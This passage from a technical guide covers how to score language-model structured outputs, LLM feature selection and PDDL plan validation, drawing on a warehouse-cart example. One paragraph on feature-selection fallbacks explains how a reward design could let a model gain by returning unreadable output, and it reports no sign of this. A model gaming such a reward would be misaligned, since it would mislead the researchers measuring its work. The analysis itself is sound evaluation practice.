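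Cutting an overlong list to the required length can make it valid while leaving its values in the wrong positions. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 models for 294 integers and kept the first 294 when an answer was longer. This was reasonable for identifying a model from the numbers it chose. But suppose the correct counts are [3,0,4,2,3] and a model returns [0,3,0,4,2,3], adding a count for a non-existent bin 0. The schema would reject this list. If a repair script cut it to five integers, the result would be [0,3,0,4,2], which satisfies the schema but has every count wrong.

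The same study suggests that when a model has to invent a number, the number isn't purely random. A classifier identified the right model from a single list 92.7% of the time. Invented counts may therefore add a consistent bias to the labels.

A list can also be in the right order but have the wrong contents. *SortBench* (2025), a test of sorting, therefore scores out-of-order pairs, added items and missing items separately. In an example from *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B received 32 numbers to sort and returned 34, all in the right order. The two extra numbers were −85 and −34, the negatives of two numbers in the list.

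Models seem to find it harder to locate an item by its position than to count items. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.5 9B could count lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly. But when asked for the item at a given position in a 20-item list, it was right 83.9% of the time counting from the start and 16.1% counting from the end. Reasoning before answering raised the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3.6 35B, from 63% to 94% across such tasks. These tests involved reading lists, so they are only indirect evidence about writing them, but they suggest that a list of counts with the right length could easily have values in the wrong places.

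Scale errors occur when a model has to combine a number with a unit. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found error rates of up to 20% when Llama 3.1 8B translated numbers with large units such as "million" between Chinese and English. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested models on comparisons such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The models' errors were systematic and more common when the quantities were close. The results suggest models rely on separate cues from the numbers and the units instead of first converting both quantities to the same unit.

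Such errors are less common in ordinary financial questions. *FinChain* (2025) found unit or precision errors on 1.5% to 6% of 200 questions, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5-mini rounded 175.5 credits down to 175 before multiplying by the price.

### The Structured Output Benchmark

In April 2026, Singh and colleagues published the most direct comparison of valid form and correct values. Their benchmark has 5,000 records from Wikipedia passages, 209 from scanned or digital documents and 115 from meetings. The models received every source as text, so that the scores would measure extraction and not vision or speech recognition. All 21 models ran at temperature zero, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

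| Source | Best value accuracy | Model | Best share of records entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 | 52.6% |
| Text from documents | 67.2% | Gemma 4 31B | 13.0% |
| Meeting transcripts | 23.7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% or less |

The median model's schema compliance was 97.5% on text. Compliance was lower on transcripts, but most models still reached at least 80%. Enforcing the schema on the transcripts barely changed value accuracy, with differences between −0.7 and +3.3 points for the three models tested.

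The transcripts are harder partly because they are about eight times as long as the Wikipedia passages. The 23.7% probably understates what the models got right. Value accuracy penalises "First of December" where the gold label has "December 1st", and an ISBN without the prefix "ISBN:". It also compares lists position by position, so two action items in the opposite order both count as wrong. On the same transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a token overlap of 46.4%, about twice its value accuracy. That suggests differences in wording explain part of the shortfall, although token overlap also gives credit for some wrong answers.

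No model led on all three sources. GPT-5.4 ranked third on text but ninth on documents, so the engineer should test models on real warehouse orders instead of relying on an overall ranking.

The makers' own model, Interfaze-Beta, came sixth overall. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to draft gold answers for the text records, and people then accepted or edited the drafts. They also used it to check the gold answers for all three sources. Exact matching could favour a model whose wording influenced the gold answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash has the top score on transcripts. The makers have released the data and code, so others can check this.

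A later leaderboard from Interfaze covers 28 models. The best value accuracy on text rose slightly, to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best scores on the other two sources did not change.

### How other benchmarks count errors

On LLMStructBench, the set of synthetic office emails described earlier, GPT-4o scored 0.96 for individual fields but only 0.52 for whole records. Tenckhoff and colleagues calculate the first score from the field names (25%) and the values (75%), with partial credit for similar text. The second score is the share of perfect records, reduced slightly if some outputs fail altogether.

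The partial credit is generous. A text value gets full marks if at most 10% of its characters would need to change. For example, the date 06.10.2023 gets full marks when the right date is 05.10.2023, because only one of the ten characters is different. The field score also seems to leave out failed outputs. Phi3 3.8B, which often returned unusable text, scored 0.95 on fields and 0.01 on whole records. Of GPT-4o's 473 imperfect records, 96.4% had at least one wrong value and none had a missing field, so a schema check would have caught few of them.

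In Ferguson and colleagues' method, the schema specifies a scoring rule for each field. Identifiers must match exactly, amounts can differ by a small margin, and a language model judges whether two names or descriptions mean the same thing. Using a judge avoids the "United States" problem, but the judge can make mistakes. The method also separates omissions, where the model being scored leaves out information in the document, from hallucinations, where it adds information that isn't there. The swapped warehouse counts contain one of each, since the model leaves out four items from bin 3 and invents four in bin 2.

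Before scoring, the LlamaIndex benchmark uses a program to pair each record in the output with a gold record, ignoring the order of the records, so that as few values as possible differ. A missing row then lowers the score only for that row. This works well for invoices, but it would be wrong for the cart's plan, where the order of the steps matters, and for the counts, where each count's position identifies its bin.

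In *ExtractBench Pro*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on 100 synthetic documents in November. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on values but got only 59 documents entirely right. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 scored 93.1% and got 61 right, the most of any system. The researchers chose documents that had proved difficult in earlier trials, so error rates on ordinary documents should be lower. They work for LlamaIndex, whose product is among the top scorers.

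Their examples show how one mistake can spread through a record. In a broadcasting report, applying a cap incorrectly to a single row would make 21 of the 35 requested values wrong. In a list of investments, ignoring one amendment would make 308 of 3,986 values wrong. The first record would score 40% and the second about 92%, although each contains a single mistake in reasoning, because value accuracy depends on how many values are wrong rather than how many mistakes the model made.

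### When the gold label is wrong

So far we have treated the gold labels as correct, but the people and models that write them make mistakes too. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, examined public datasets of financial text, lease contracts and personal information after noticing that many apparent model errors were mistakes in the gold labels. Some labels were plainly wrong. Others were inconsistent, with a type of item extracted from one text but not from a similar one. Some instructions were also too vague for any answer to be clearly right.

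Goh and Mueller give no error rates. Their company, Cleanlab, sells software that detects such errors. They also released four datasets with more carefully checked labels, two of them corrected versions of the old ones. In the financial dataset, they removed five ambiguous or overlapping fields and merged two others. In the personal information dataset, GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right but only 46% of the records entirely right, even with the cleaner labels.

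Careful labelling is slow. Annotators spent about 68 hours on the 35 documents in the benchmark by Ferguson and colleagues, including eight hours on each financial filing. A faster method is to run several extraction systems and accept the values on which they all agree, as Zhang and colleagues at LlamaIndex did for many of their real documents. But if all the systems make the same mistake, the wrong value becomes a gold label.

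Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of their text records still have an error in the gold label. The effect on a score is easy to bound. Let g be the share of records with a wrong gold label, M the measured share of exact matches and A the true share of correct records. When the gold label is right, the model matches it only if the model is also right (leaving aside differences in wording). M and A can therefore differ only on the records with a wrong gold label:

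M − g ≤ A ≤ M + g

With g = 3%, a measured score of 52.6% means that the true figure is between 49.6% and 55.6%, before allowing for sampling error.

Comparisons between models are less certain. If one model is right on all the mislabelled records and another reproduces the wrong gold labels, those records put the second model 3 points ahead when it should be 3 points behind, so the measured gap is off by 6 points. This is the worst case, and the share of wrong values is probably lower than the share of records that contain one. But the top three models on text are only 0.5 points apart in value accuracy, so wrong gold labels could still change their order.

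Gold errors matter most when the model is very good. Suppose 3% of the gold labels are wrong, and a model gets 99% of records right and never reproduces a wrong gold label. If its errors are independent of the gold errors, it will score 0.99 × 0.97, or about 96%. Wrong gold labels will account for about three quarters of the 4% of records that appear to be wrong. A perfect model would score 97%, and a higher score would mean the model was reproducing some of the gold errors.

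An engineer who needs 99% of warehouse records to be right can't confirm that they are if 3% of the gold labels are wrong. The usual remedy is to recheck every order where the model and the gold label disagree. That finds many of the gold errors, but it misses any order where both are wrong in the same way, so the corrected score will tend to be too high. The engineer should also recheck a random sample of the orders where the two agree.

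## Judging a selection of features

The list of sensors in a warehouse label is harder to score than the counts because several selections of sensors may work equally well, while each order has only one right list of counts. The previous section simplified this by treating one pair of sensors as the gold label.

Feature selection means choosing k of the d available inputs, or features, and training a predictor on those alone. The resulting predictor takes less compute to run and is easier to understand, and leaving out irrelevant inputs can make it more accurate. Suppose the cart has ten sensors, and the engineer wants to predict from their readings whether a pick will fail. A classical selector needs past readings with known outcomes. The LASSO, for example, fits a linear formula with a penalty on large weights. The penalty sets many weights to zero, and the selector keeps the features with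 nonzero weights. A language model can choose without this data, because it can judge from the sensors' names which ones are likely to matter.

### Choosing from names

An earlier method had asked GPT-3 a yes-or-no question about each feature. Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024), in *LLM-Select*, tested three approaches that need only the text of the model's answer:

- **Scoring:** the prompt names one feature and the outcome, and the model returns an importance score between 0 and 1. A program keeps the k features with the highest scores.
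- **Ranking:** the prompt lists all the features, and the model puts them in order of importance. The program keeps the first k.
- **Sequential choice:** the model adds one feature at a time. After each choice, the program trains a predictor and puts its accuracy in the next prompt, so this approach does get some feedback from the data.

On 14 small datasets, GPT-4 selected features about as well as the classical methods, whichever approach it used. Four of the datasets came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Smaller models were less reliable. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did well on a new dataset about YouTube but little better than random selection on a new one about basketball.

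Some later systems also give the model summary statistics for each feature, such as its average, range and share of missing values. These statistics don't show how the feature relates to the outcome the engineer wants to predict unless they are split by that outcome.

### Why there is usually no gold subset

Jeong and colleagues point out that nobody can say what the true importance score of "blood pressure" is for predicting heart failure. They compared the models' scores with six standard measures of importance, and the scores did not consistently follow any one of them.

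Features can also be interchangeable. Suppose the cart measures both the pressure in its gripper and the current drawn by the gripper's motor, and the two readings rise and fall together. Either reading is useful in combination with the bin scales, but using both adds almost nothing. If the gold label lists the pressure sensor, exact matching rejects an equally good selection that lists the motor current instead. The best subset also depends on how many features are allowed and on the type of predictor.

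The engineer therefore has to judge a selection by how well a predictor works with it. This test doesn't catch the error of selecting a feature that is known only after the outcome. For example, an error light that comes on after a failed pick would predict failures perfectly, but too late to be useful. The engineer should remove such features before anyone selects from the list, as Jeong and colleagues did with some of their larger datasets.

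### Five checks, cheapest first

1. Every name in the selection is on the list of available features.
2. No name appears twice.
3. The selection has the requested size.
4. The model makes a similar selection when asked again.
5. A predictor trained on the selection performs about as well as one trained on a classical selection of the same size.

The first three checks are exact, but a program that cleans up the answer can hide their results. Suppose the engineer asks for four sensors and the model returns the bin scales twice, the gripper pressure and a camera that doesn't exist. Removing the duplicate and the invented name leaves two sensors. If the program saves only the cleaned list, the engineer will compare a selection of two with a classical selection of four. The engineer may then conclude that the model chose badly, when it failed to follow the instructions.

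The fifth check requires selections of equal size because a larger selection usually contains more information. The classical selector must also use only the rows used to train the predictor. If it uses the test rows and their outcomes, it can pick features that happen to fit those rows, and its score will be too high. A random selection of the same size is a useful second comparison because on some datasets almost any large subset works.

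### Measuring overlap between runs

The usual measure of overlap between two selections A and B is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features in both by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For {a, b, c, d} and {b, c, d, e}, three features are in both and five are in at least one, so J = 3/5 = 0.6.

Whether 0.6 is high depends on how many features there were to choose from. Two selections of 8 features from 10 must share at least six, so their overlap can't be below 6/10. If both are random, they share six features with probability 28/45, seven with probability 16/45 and all eight with probability 1/45. The expected overlap is

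(28/45) × 6/10 + (16/45) × 7/9 + (1/45) × 1 ≈ 0.67

The chance level is much lower for smaller selections. *Band-Selection Stability and Semantic Segmentation Performance* (2026) reports a chance level of about 0.11 for two random choices of 25 from 128.

Kuncheva's consistency index compares two selections of the same size and corrects for the overlap expected by chance. For selections that each contain k of n features and share r, *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) gives the index as (rn − k²) / (k(n − k)). Identical selections score 1, and random ones average 0. With ten features available, two selections of four that share three have the same Jaccard index, 0.6, as two selections of eight that share six, but the first pair scores 0.58 on Kuncheva's index and the second scores −0.25.

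Language models often return selections of different sizes. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, extended the index to cover this. For M runs, let p_f be the share of runs that select feature f, and let k̄ be the average number of features selected. Then:

s_f² = M/(M − 1) × p_f(1 − p_f)

stability = 1 − (average of s_f² over all d features) / ((k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d))

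Suppose five runs each select two of the ten sensors. All five include the bin scales, three add the gripper pressure and two add the motor current. The variance s_f² is 0.3 for the gripper pressure, 0.3 for the motor current and 0 for the rest, so the average over the ten sensors is 0.06. The denominator is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the stability is 1 − 0.06/0.16, or about 0.63. Nogueira and colleagues adopt a scale on which values above 0.75 are excellent and values below 0.40 are poor.

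In this example, the score is below 0.75 only because the runs differ in which of two interchangeable sensors they select. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares measures that account for such similarities. The adjusted measures gave very different results from the unadjusted measure across all 16,384 possible pairs of subsets of seven features. The engineer should therefore check whether the features that change between runs are interchangeable before treating a low score as a problem. As with the counts, a high score doesn't show that a selection is good.

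### A comparison with classical selectors

The most direct test of the fifth check is *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?* (Memar, Wang and Agah, October 2026), which used 18 public datasets with 11 to 100 features each. It used ten to tune a language model, two to choose between versions of it, and six for the comparison. Three of those six involve predicting a category, and the other three involve predicting a number.

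The language models were Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024. They received feature names, summary statistics and a description of the task, but no individual rows. One version of the Qwen prompt also included two worked examples. The researchers tuned two further versions of Qwen by reinforcement learning, rewarding accurate predictions and slightly penalizing each feature kept. Each model answered four times per dataset at temperature 0.7. The researchers then trained the same type of predictor on every selection, using five random splits of the data.

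The table gives averages over the three datasets of each kind. ROC-AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For R², 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Selector | ROC-AUC (categories) | R² (numbers) | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all features) | 0.909 | 0.701 | 100% |
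| LASSO | 0.910 | 0.620 | 67% |
| Boruta | 0.899 | 0.662 | 38% |
| XGBoost importance | 0.897 | 0.689 | 49% |
| mRMR | 0.889 | 0.692 | 49% |
| Llama 70B | 0.878 | 0.682 | 61% |
| Qwen 7B with examples | 0.823 | 0.573 | 32% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.819 | 0.571 | 30% |
| Qwen 7B, second tuned version | 0.817 | 0.567 | 32% |
| Qwen 7B, first tuned version | 0.799 | 0.596 | 33% |

The averages don't show one clear failure, on a dataset of student grades. Although all of Qwen's answers on that dataset were readable, the predictor's R² was 0.305 with all features but −0.039 with Qwen's selection, which is worse than always predicting the average grade.

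Llama kept twice as many features as Qwen, so the table doesn't show that Llama chooses better ones. The classical selectors also had two advantages. Most kept more features than Qwen, and they had seen the whole dataset, including the test rows.

Memar and colleagues therefore reran three of the classical selectors on only the training rows, limiting them to about 33% of the features. The selectors reached a ROC-AUC of 0.872 to 0.890 and an R² of 0.631 to 0.663, still well above the first tuned Qwen's 0.799 and 0.596. They did better on five of the six datasets in every split. Five splits are too few for a formal significance test, but the gap is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. The study did not make this comparison for Llama at the size of Llama's own selection, and it did not include random selection.

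### When a failed answer keeps every feature

Qwen without examples or tuning returned a readable selection in all 24 answers. Each of the other four language-model selectors failed once in 24. When an answer was missing or invalid, the program kept all the features and recorded the failure.

This fallback can make a failed answer look good. Using all the features gave the best average rank in the study, so a model that never returned a readable answer would have tied for first. The actual effect was small. If Llama's one failure was on a category dataset, the fallback raised the average of 0.878 by at most about 0.005.

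The fallback is riskier when the score is also a training reward. The tuned models' reward was the predictor's performance minus 0.01 times the share of features kept. With the category averages above, the reward for a failed answer would be 0.909 − 0.01 = 0.899, compared with about 0.816 for a typical Qwen selection. Unless training penalised failures separately, it would have rewarded unreadable output. The tuned models rarely failed in the final test, so they don't seem to have learned to exploit the fallback.

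The fallback also distorts overlap. If two runs both fail, both selections contain every feature and their Jaccard index is 1. Memar and colleagues avoided this by measuring overlap only between valid answers.

A different fallback may have affected a test of newer models. In *LLM-FS*, Gill, Haneef K and Madhu Kumar (2026) asked several models to score 2,381 features for detecting malicious software and kept the top 341. They replaced any invalid score with a neutral 0.5. The features selected using GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave identical results on every accuracy measure with all four types of predictor, and both sets did worse than random selection. With one type, for example, accuracy was 92.2% for both models and 94.0% for random selection.

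Two models from different companies are unlikely to choose the same 341 features independently. They may have matched because most of their scores were invalid, so that nearly all the features tied at the fallback score of 0.5 and the software broke the ties in the same way. The paper doesn't explain the match, and it reports that the models usually returned valid scores. A count of the fallback scores for each model would show whether this explanation is right.

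### Testing whether the names matter

Memar and colleagues also tested what Qwen's selections depended on. They hid the names of the dataset and the outcome, then compared three versions of the feature names: the originals, anonymous labels, and the originals reassigned so that every name was on the wrong column. Each column kept its own statistics. They also kept the number of selected features the same in all three versions, because renaming features can also change how many a model selects.

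| Feature names | ROC-AUC (categories) | R² (numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.775 | 0.556 |
| Anonymous | 0.759 | 0.359 |
| Shuffled | 0.767 | 0.395 |

The original names helped a lot when the outcome was a number but little when it was a category. On a dataset of house prices, shuffling the names lowered R² from 0.886 to 0.542. Qwen often chose the same names as before (a Jaccard index of 0.36) but none of the same columns, so it was evidently following the names even where the statistics did not fit them. If someone had swapped the labels of two sensors on the cart, a model like this could choose the wrong sensor, and the selection would still pass the first four checks.

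A drop in performance after hiding the names doesn't show whether the model was using general knowledge or remembering a public dataset. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) makes this point about its own test, and therefore adds datasets that are synthetic or newer than the models.

### What is known about stronger models

The results for Qwen and Llama are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, which are far more capable. There seem to be no direct tests of those models as feature selectors, but there is some related evidence.

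*LLM4FS* (Li and Xiu, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 on four public datasets. The features the models selected performed about as well as those selected by classical methods, though slightly worse in some cases. The results improved when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini received about 200 rows of data and applied classical selectors to those rows.

In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on numerical prediction. With only five example rows, correct names raised the median R² by 0.34 compared with no names, while shuffled names raised it by only 0.05. So, at least for prediction, stronger models also benefit from names mainly when the names match the data.

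Access to the data doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In *SleuthBench* (2026), six recent models could run Python code to answer questions about how much features contribute to an outcome. They answered 41.9% of the questions correctly on average, with scores ranging from 18.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 71.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

For the warehouse, the engineer will have to run the comparison with the actual model and sensors. The feature-selection studies above choose one subset for a whole dataset, so training a predictor can test it directly. The warehouse labels contain a separate selection for each order, and a single order has too little data to train a predictor. The engineer can group similar orders, such as those with fragile items, and test whether the sensors most often selected for a group predict its failed picks as well as a classical selection of the same size. This tests only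 the typical selection, so a bad choice for one unusual order could still go undetected.

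## Checking a plan by executing it

The steps in a warehouse label are easier to judge than the sensors because the warehouse has explicit rules, such as that the cart can't take an item from a bin it hasn't reached. If the engineer writes these rules in a form that a program can read, the program can execute a plan in a model of the warehouse and check whether it works. This check doesn't require a gold plan, which helps because many plans can be right. The order for 12 items takes the cart to four bins, which it can visit in any of 24 sequences, and exact matching against one gold plan would reject the other 23.

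### States, actions and goals

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a planning task by its possible states, its actions, an initial state, a set of goal states and a transition function γ. γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, and it is undefined if a is impossible in s.

In classical planning, a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must already hold, and effects, which are facts that the action adds or deletes. If the preconditions hold, the next state follows from a formula that Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, state as:

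γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

This removes the facts that the action deletes from the current state, then includes the facts that it adds.

Researchers usually write planning tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file lists the types of object, the possible facts and the actions. A task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The engineer would write one domain file for the warehouse and a task file for each order.

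A smaller task shows how this works. A package is in bin 3, the cart is at the packing table with an empty gripper, and the goal is to have the package on the table. The cart has three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive from x to y | cart at x | cart at y | cart at x |
| pick up package at x | cart at x, package at x, gripper empty | cart holds package | package at x, gripper empty |
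| put down package at x | cart at x, cart holds package | package at x, gripper empty | cart holds package |

### What the validator does

A plan validator works as follows:

1. It parses the plan into actions and rejects any action or object that the model doesn't contain.
2. It sets the current state to the initial state.
3. It tests the next action's preconditions in the current state. If one is false, it stops and reports the failure.
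4. If they all hold, it applies the action's effects and returns to step 3 for the next action.
5. After the last action, it tests whether every fact in the goal is true.

VAL is the standard program for checking a plan by executing it, and *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes its procedure the same way. When a plan fails, VAL can also report the first impossible step and which of its preconditions were false.

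Suppose a language model returns this plan: pick up the package at bin 3, drive from the table to bin 3, drive back to the table, put down the package. It contains the four right actions, so a check that only looked for them would accept it. The validator stops at the first action because the cart is still at the table. If the first two actions change places, the plan works:

| Action | Cart | Package | Gripper |
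|---|---|---|---|
| (initial state) | table | bin 3 | empty |
| drive from table to bin 3 | bin 3 | bin 3 | empty |
| pick up package at bin 3 | bin 3 | in gripper | full |
| drive from bin 3 to table | table | in gripper | full |
| put down package at table | table | table | empty |

Suppose the cart drives to bin 5, then to bin 3, picks up the package, drives to bin 1, returns to the table and puts the package down. Every action is possible and the goal is true at the end, so this plan is also valid, but it takes six actions instead of four. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) measures such waste as (cost of the plan − lowest possible cost) / lowest possible cost, which here is (6 − 4)/4, or 50%.

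The steps in the warehouse labels are less explicit than these actions. "Pick 4" doesn't name a bin, so the program has to use the cart's current location. If a label lists "go to bin 1", "pick 3", "pick 4" and "go to bin 3" in that order, the program will take seven items from bin 1. If bin 1 has enough stock, every precondition holds and only the goal test will reveal the error. Requiring the model to write "pick 4 from bin 3" would let the validator find the error at the step where it occurs.

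Validators can have bugs too. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) notes that VAL's code for plans with timed, overlapping actions is hard to inspect, and offers a validator with a machine-checked proof of correctness. This matters less for plans in which a cart does one thing at a time.

### Language models and classical planners

For several years, the main evidence that language models could not plan came from validators. In PlanBench, a 2023 collection of planning tasks, and in related studies, models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially when researchers replaced meaningful names with arbitrary ones. These tasks were small. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks, which involve restacking blocks, have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

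Newer models have done better than that. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp created 360 new tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Some had hundreds of blocks and needed plans of more than a thousand steps. Each language model received the PDDL files, had one attempt per task and could not use tools. The classical planners, which are search programs, had 30 minutes per task. VAL checked all the language models' plans. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

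| Model or planner | Tasks solved, original names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Recalling strategies for familiar puzzles doesn't explain most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. Its reasoning showed that it recognised four of the domains by their structure even without the names. But in the four domains it never recognised, removing the names only reduced the number of tasks it solved from 141 to 134. It also solved seven fewer in the four it recognised.

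Names matter more for some models than others. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the facts in Blocksworld tasks without changing anything else. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model wrote more malformed and impossible actions but never declined to answer. An engineer whose warehouse uses codes such as "LOC_7F" could translate them into plain names in the prompt.

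PlanBench is now close to solved. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, solved 97% to 99% of the problems in four PlanBench task sets. Another language model scored these plans, so the figures could be off by a few points.

Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 competition-style tasks, nearly a third. It solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making tasks, compared with 23 for the classical planner Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of 45 planetary rover tasks, compared with 34 for LAMA, another classical planner. The classical planners usually needed only seconds on one processor core. An engineer who already has a formal model of the warehouse could therefore use a language model to read the order and a classical planner to write the steps.

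### Why another study found much weaker planning

In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published results that look far less favourable. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, ten in each of five domains, and checked the answers with a hidden PDDL model. Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution. In the offline test, a model had to write a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. In the online test, it acted one step at a time and could ask to see the current state.

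The best offline result was 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%), by GPT-4o when it wrote out its reasoning first. The best online result was 16 of 40 (40%), also by GPT-4o. Impossible actions caused most of the failures. Depending on the prompt, 46% to 64% of the offline plans for solvable tasks contained at least one impossible action.

Much of the contrast with Corrêa and colleagues probably comes from the choice of models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They chose older models without training for long reasoning to test prompting methods designed for such models. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o but also lacks that training, solved 20 tasks, while GPT-5 solved 205.

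Corrêa and colleagues gave the models formal rules, while Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues described them in prose, which a model can misread. Neither study presented the same task both ways, so it is unknown how much the format affected the results. The prose tasks were also much smaller, with shortest solutions of 2 to 63 actions. GPT-4o's 78% therefore doesn't mean that it plans better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 68% of far larger tasks.

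In the online test, an impossible action ended the attempt, so the models could not learn from the mistake and try something else. Impossible actions ended about two thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks. The researchers acknowledge that a simulator that reported such errors without ending the attempt would have favoured the online agents.

The rule doesn't explain why the models did worse online than offline, because an impossible action also makes an offline plan invalid. An online agent could have written a full plan first and then carried it out, and every successful offline plan would have fit within the step limit. Instead, the agents usually chose one action at a time and checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. The offline result is more relevant to the warehouse labels, because the model writes the whole plan before the cart moves.

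### Orders that no plan can fulfil

Some orders are impossible to fill, such as one for four items from a bin that contains only two. A validator can reject a bad plan for such an order, but it can't confirm that no plan exists. To confirm that, the engineer needs a planner that searches every reachable state. If the search finishes without reaching the goal, the task is unsolvable in the formal model.

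In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the older models recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). Of the 22 correct offline answers, 13 came from a single task in which a robot could never pick anything up. The models called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

The best current models do much better. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, 2026) tested planning in Bangla with 744 solvable problems and 256 unsolvable ones. The table shows how often three configurations declared each kind of problem impossible.

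| Configuration | Impossible problems recognised | Solvable problems wrongly called impossible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B with reasoning | 90.2% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B without reasoning | 64.1% | 41.0% |

Reasoning also made a large difference in mazes. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models pictures of 14 mazes with no route to the treasure. GPT-5.5 handled two correctly without reasoning and all 14 with reasoning set to low.

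The engineer needs both error rates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 warehouse orders are impossible and the rates in the table carry over. Qwen without reasoning would flag 32 of the 50 but also about 390 possible orders, so only 8% of its warnings would be right. GPT-6.1 Sol would flag all 50 and about eight others, so about 86% of its warnings would be right. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same problem in tasks about matching preferences, where models that seemed good at detecting impossible cases often gave the empty answer to solvable ones too. When the prompt no longer offered an empty answer, most models stopped detecting impossible cases. The warehouse schema should therefore include an explicit way to mark an order as impossible.

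Missing information is harder to notice than a contradiction. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5 handled explicit conflicts far better than tasks that lacked a necessary detail, which models often invented. Masud and colleagues made their problems impossible by changing a stated quantity, time, capacity or rule, so GPT-6.1 Sol's 99.6% is little evidence of how well it handles incomplete orders.

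Automatic retries can hide an impossible request. *ORPilot* (2026) describes a system that turns business problems into mathematical ones for a solver. When the solver finds no solution, the system prompts the language model to revise its formulation. This helps if the model made a mistake, but if the request itself is contradictory, repeated retries can produce a silent error, as they can with the sum check. The paper recommends distinguishing the two cases and telling the user which constraints conflict.

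### What a valid plan can still get wrong

A validator tests a plan only against the formal model it receives. If a language model writes that formal model, it can introduce an error that the validator will not find. Suppose the order is for a package in bin 3, but the language model writes "package at bin 2" in the task file. The planner will send the cart to bin 2, and VAL will accept the plan.

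In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini translate descriptions into PDDL task files. They accepted a file only if it parsed, fitted the domain, led to a plan that VAL accepted, and passed review by a language model acting as a critic. Many more files passed these checks than matched the reference files. Tests with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar pattern, especially for tasks with times or quantities. Some mismatches may be harmless, because two files can describe the same task differently, but for a few domains Rosa and colleagues could also test whether the files were equivalent in meaning.

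The engineer can reduce this risk by writing the domain file by hand and filling in the initial state from the stock database, so that the language model supplies only the goal. If a language model also writes the domain, *SPAR* (2025) tests it against a trusted one. It runs plans made in the generated domain in the trusted domain, where a failure suggests that the generated rules allow something impossible. It also runs plans from the trusted domain in the generated one, where a failure suggests that the generated rules forbid something possible.

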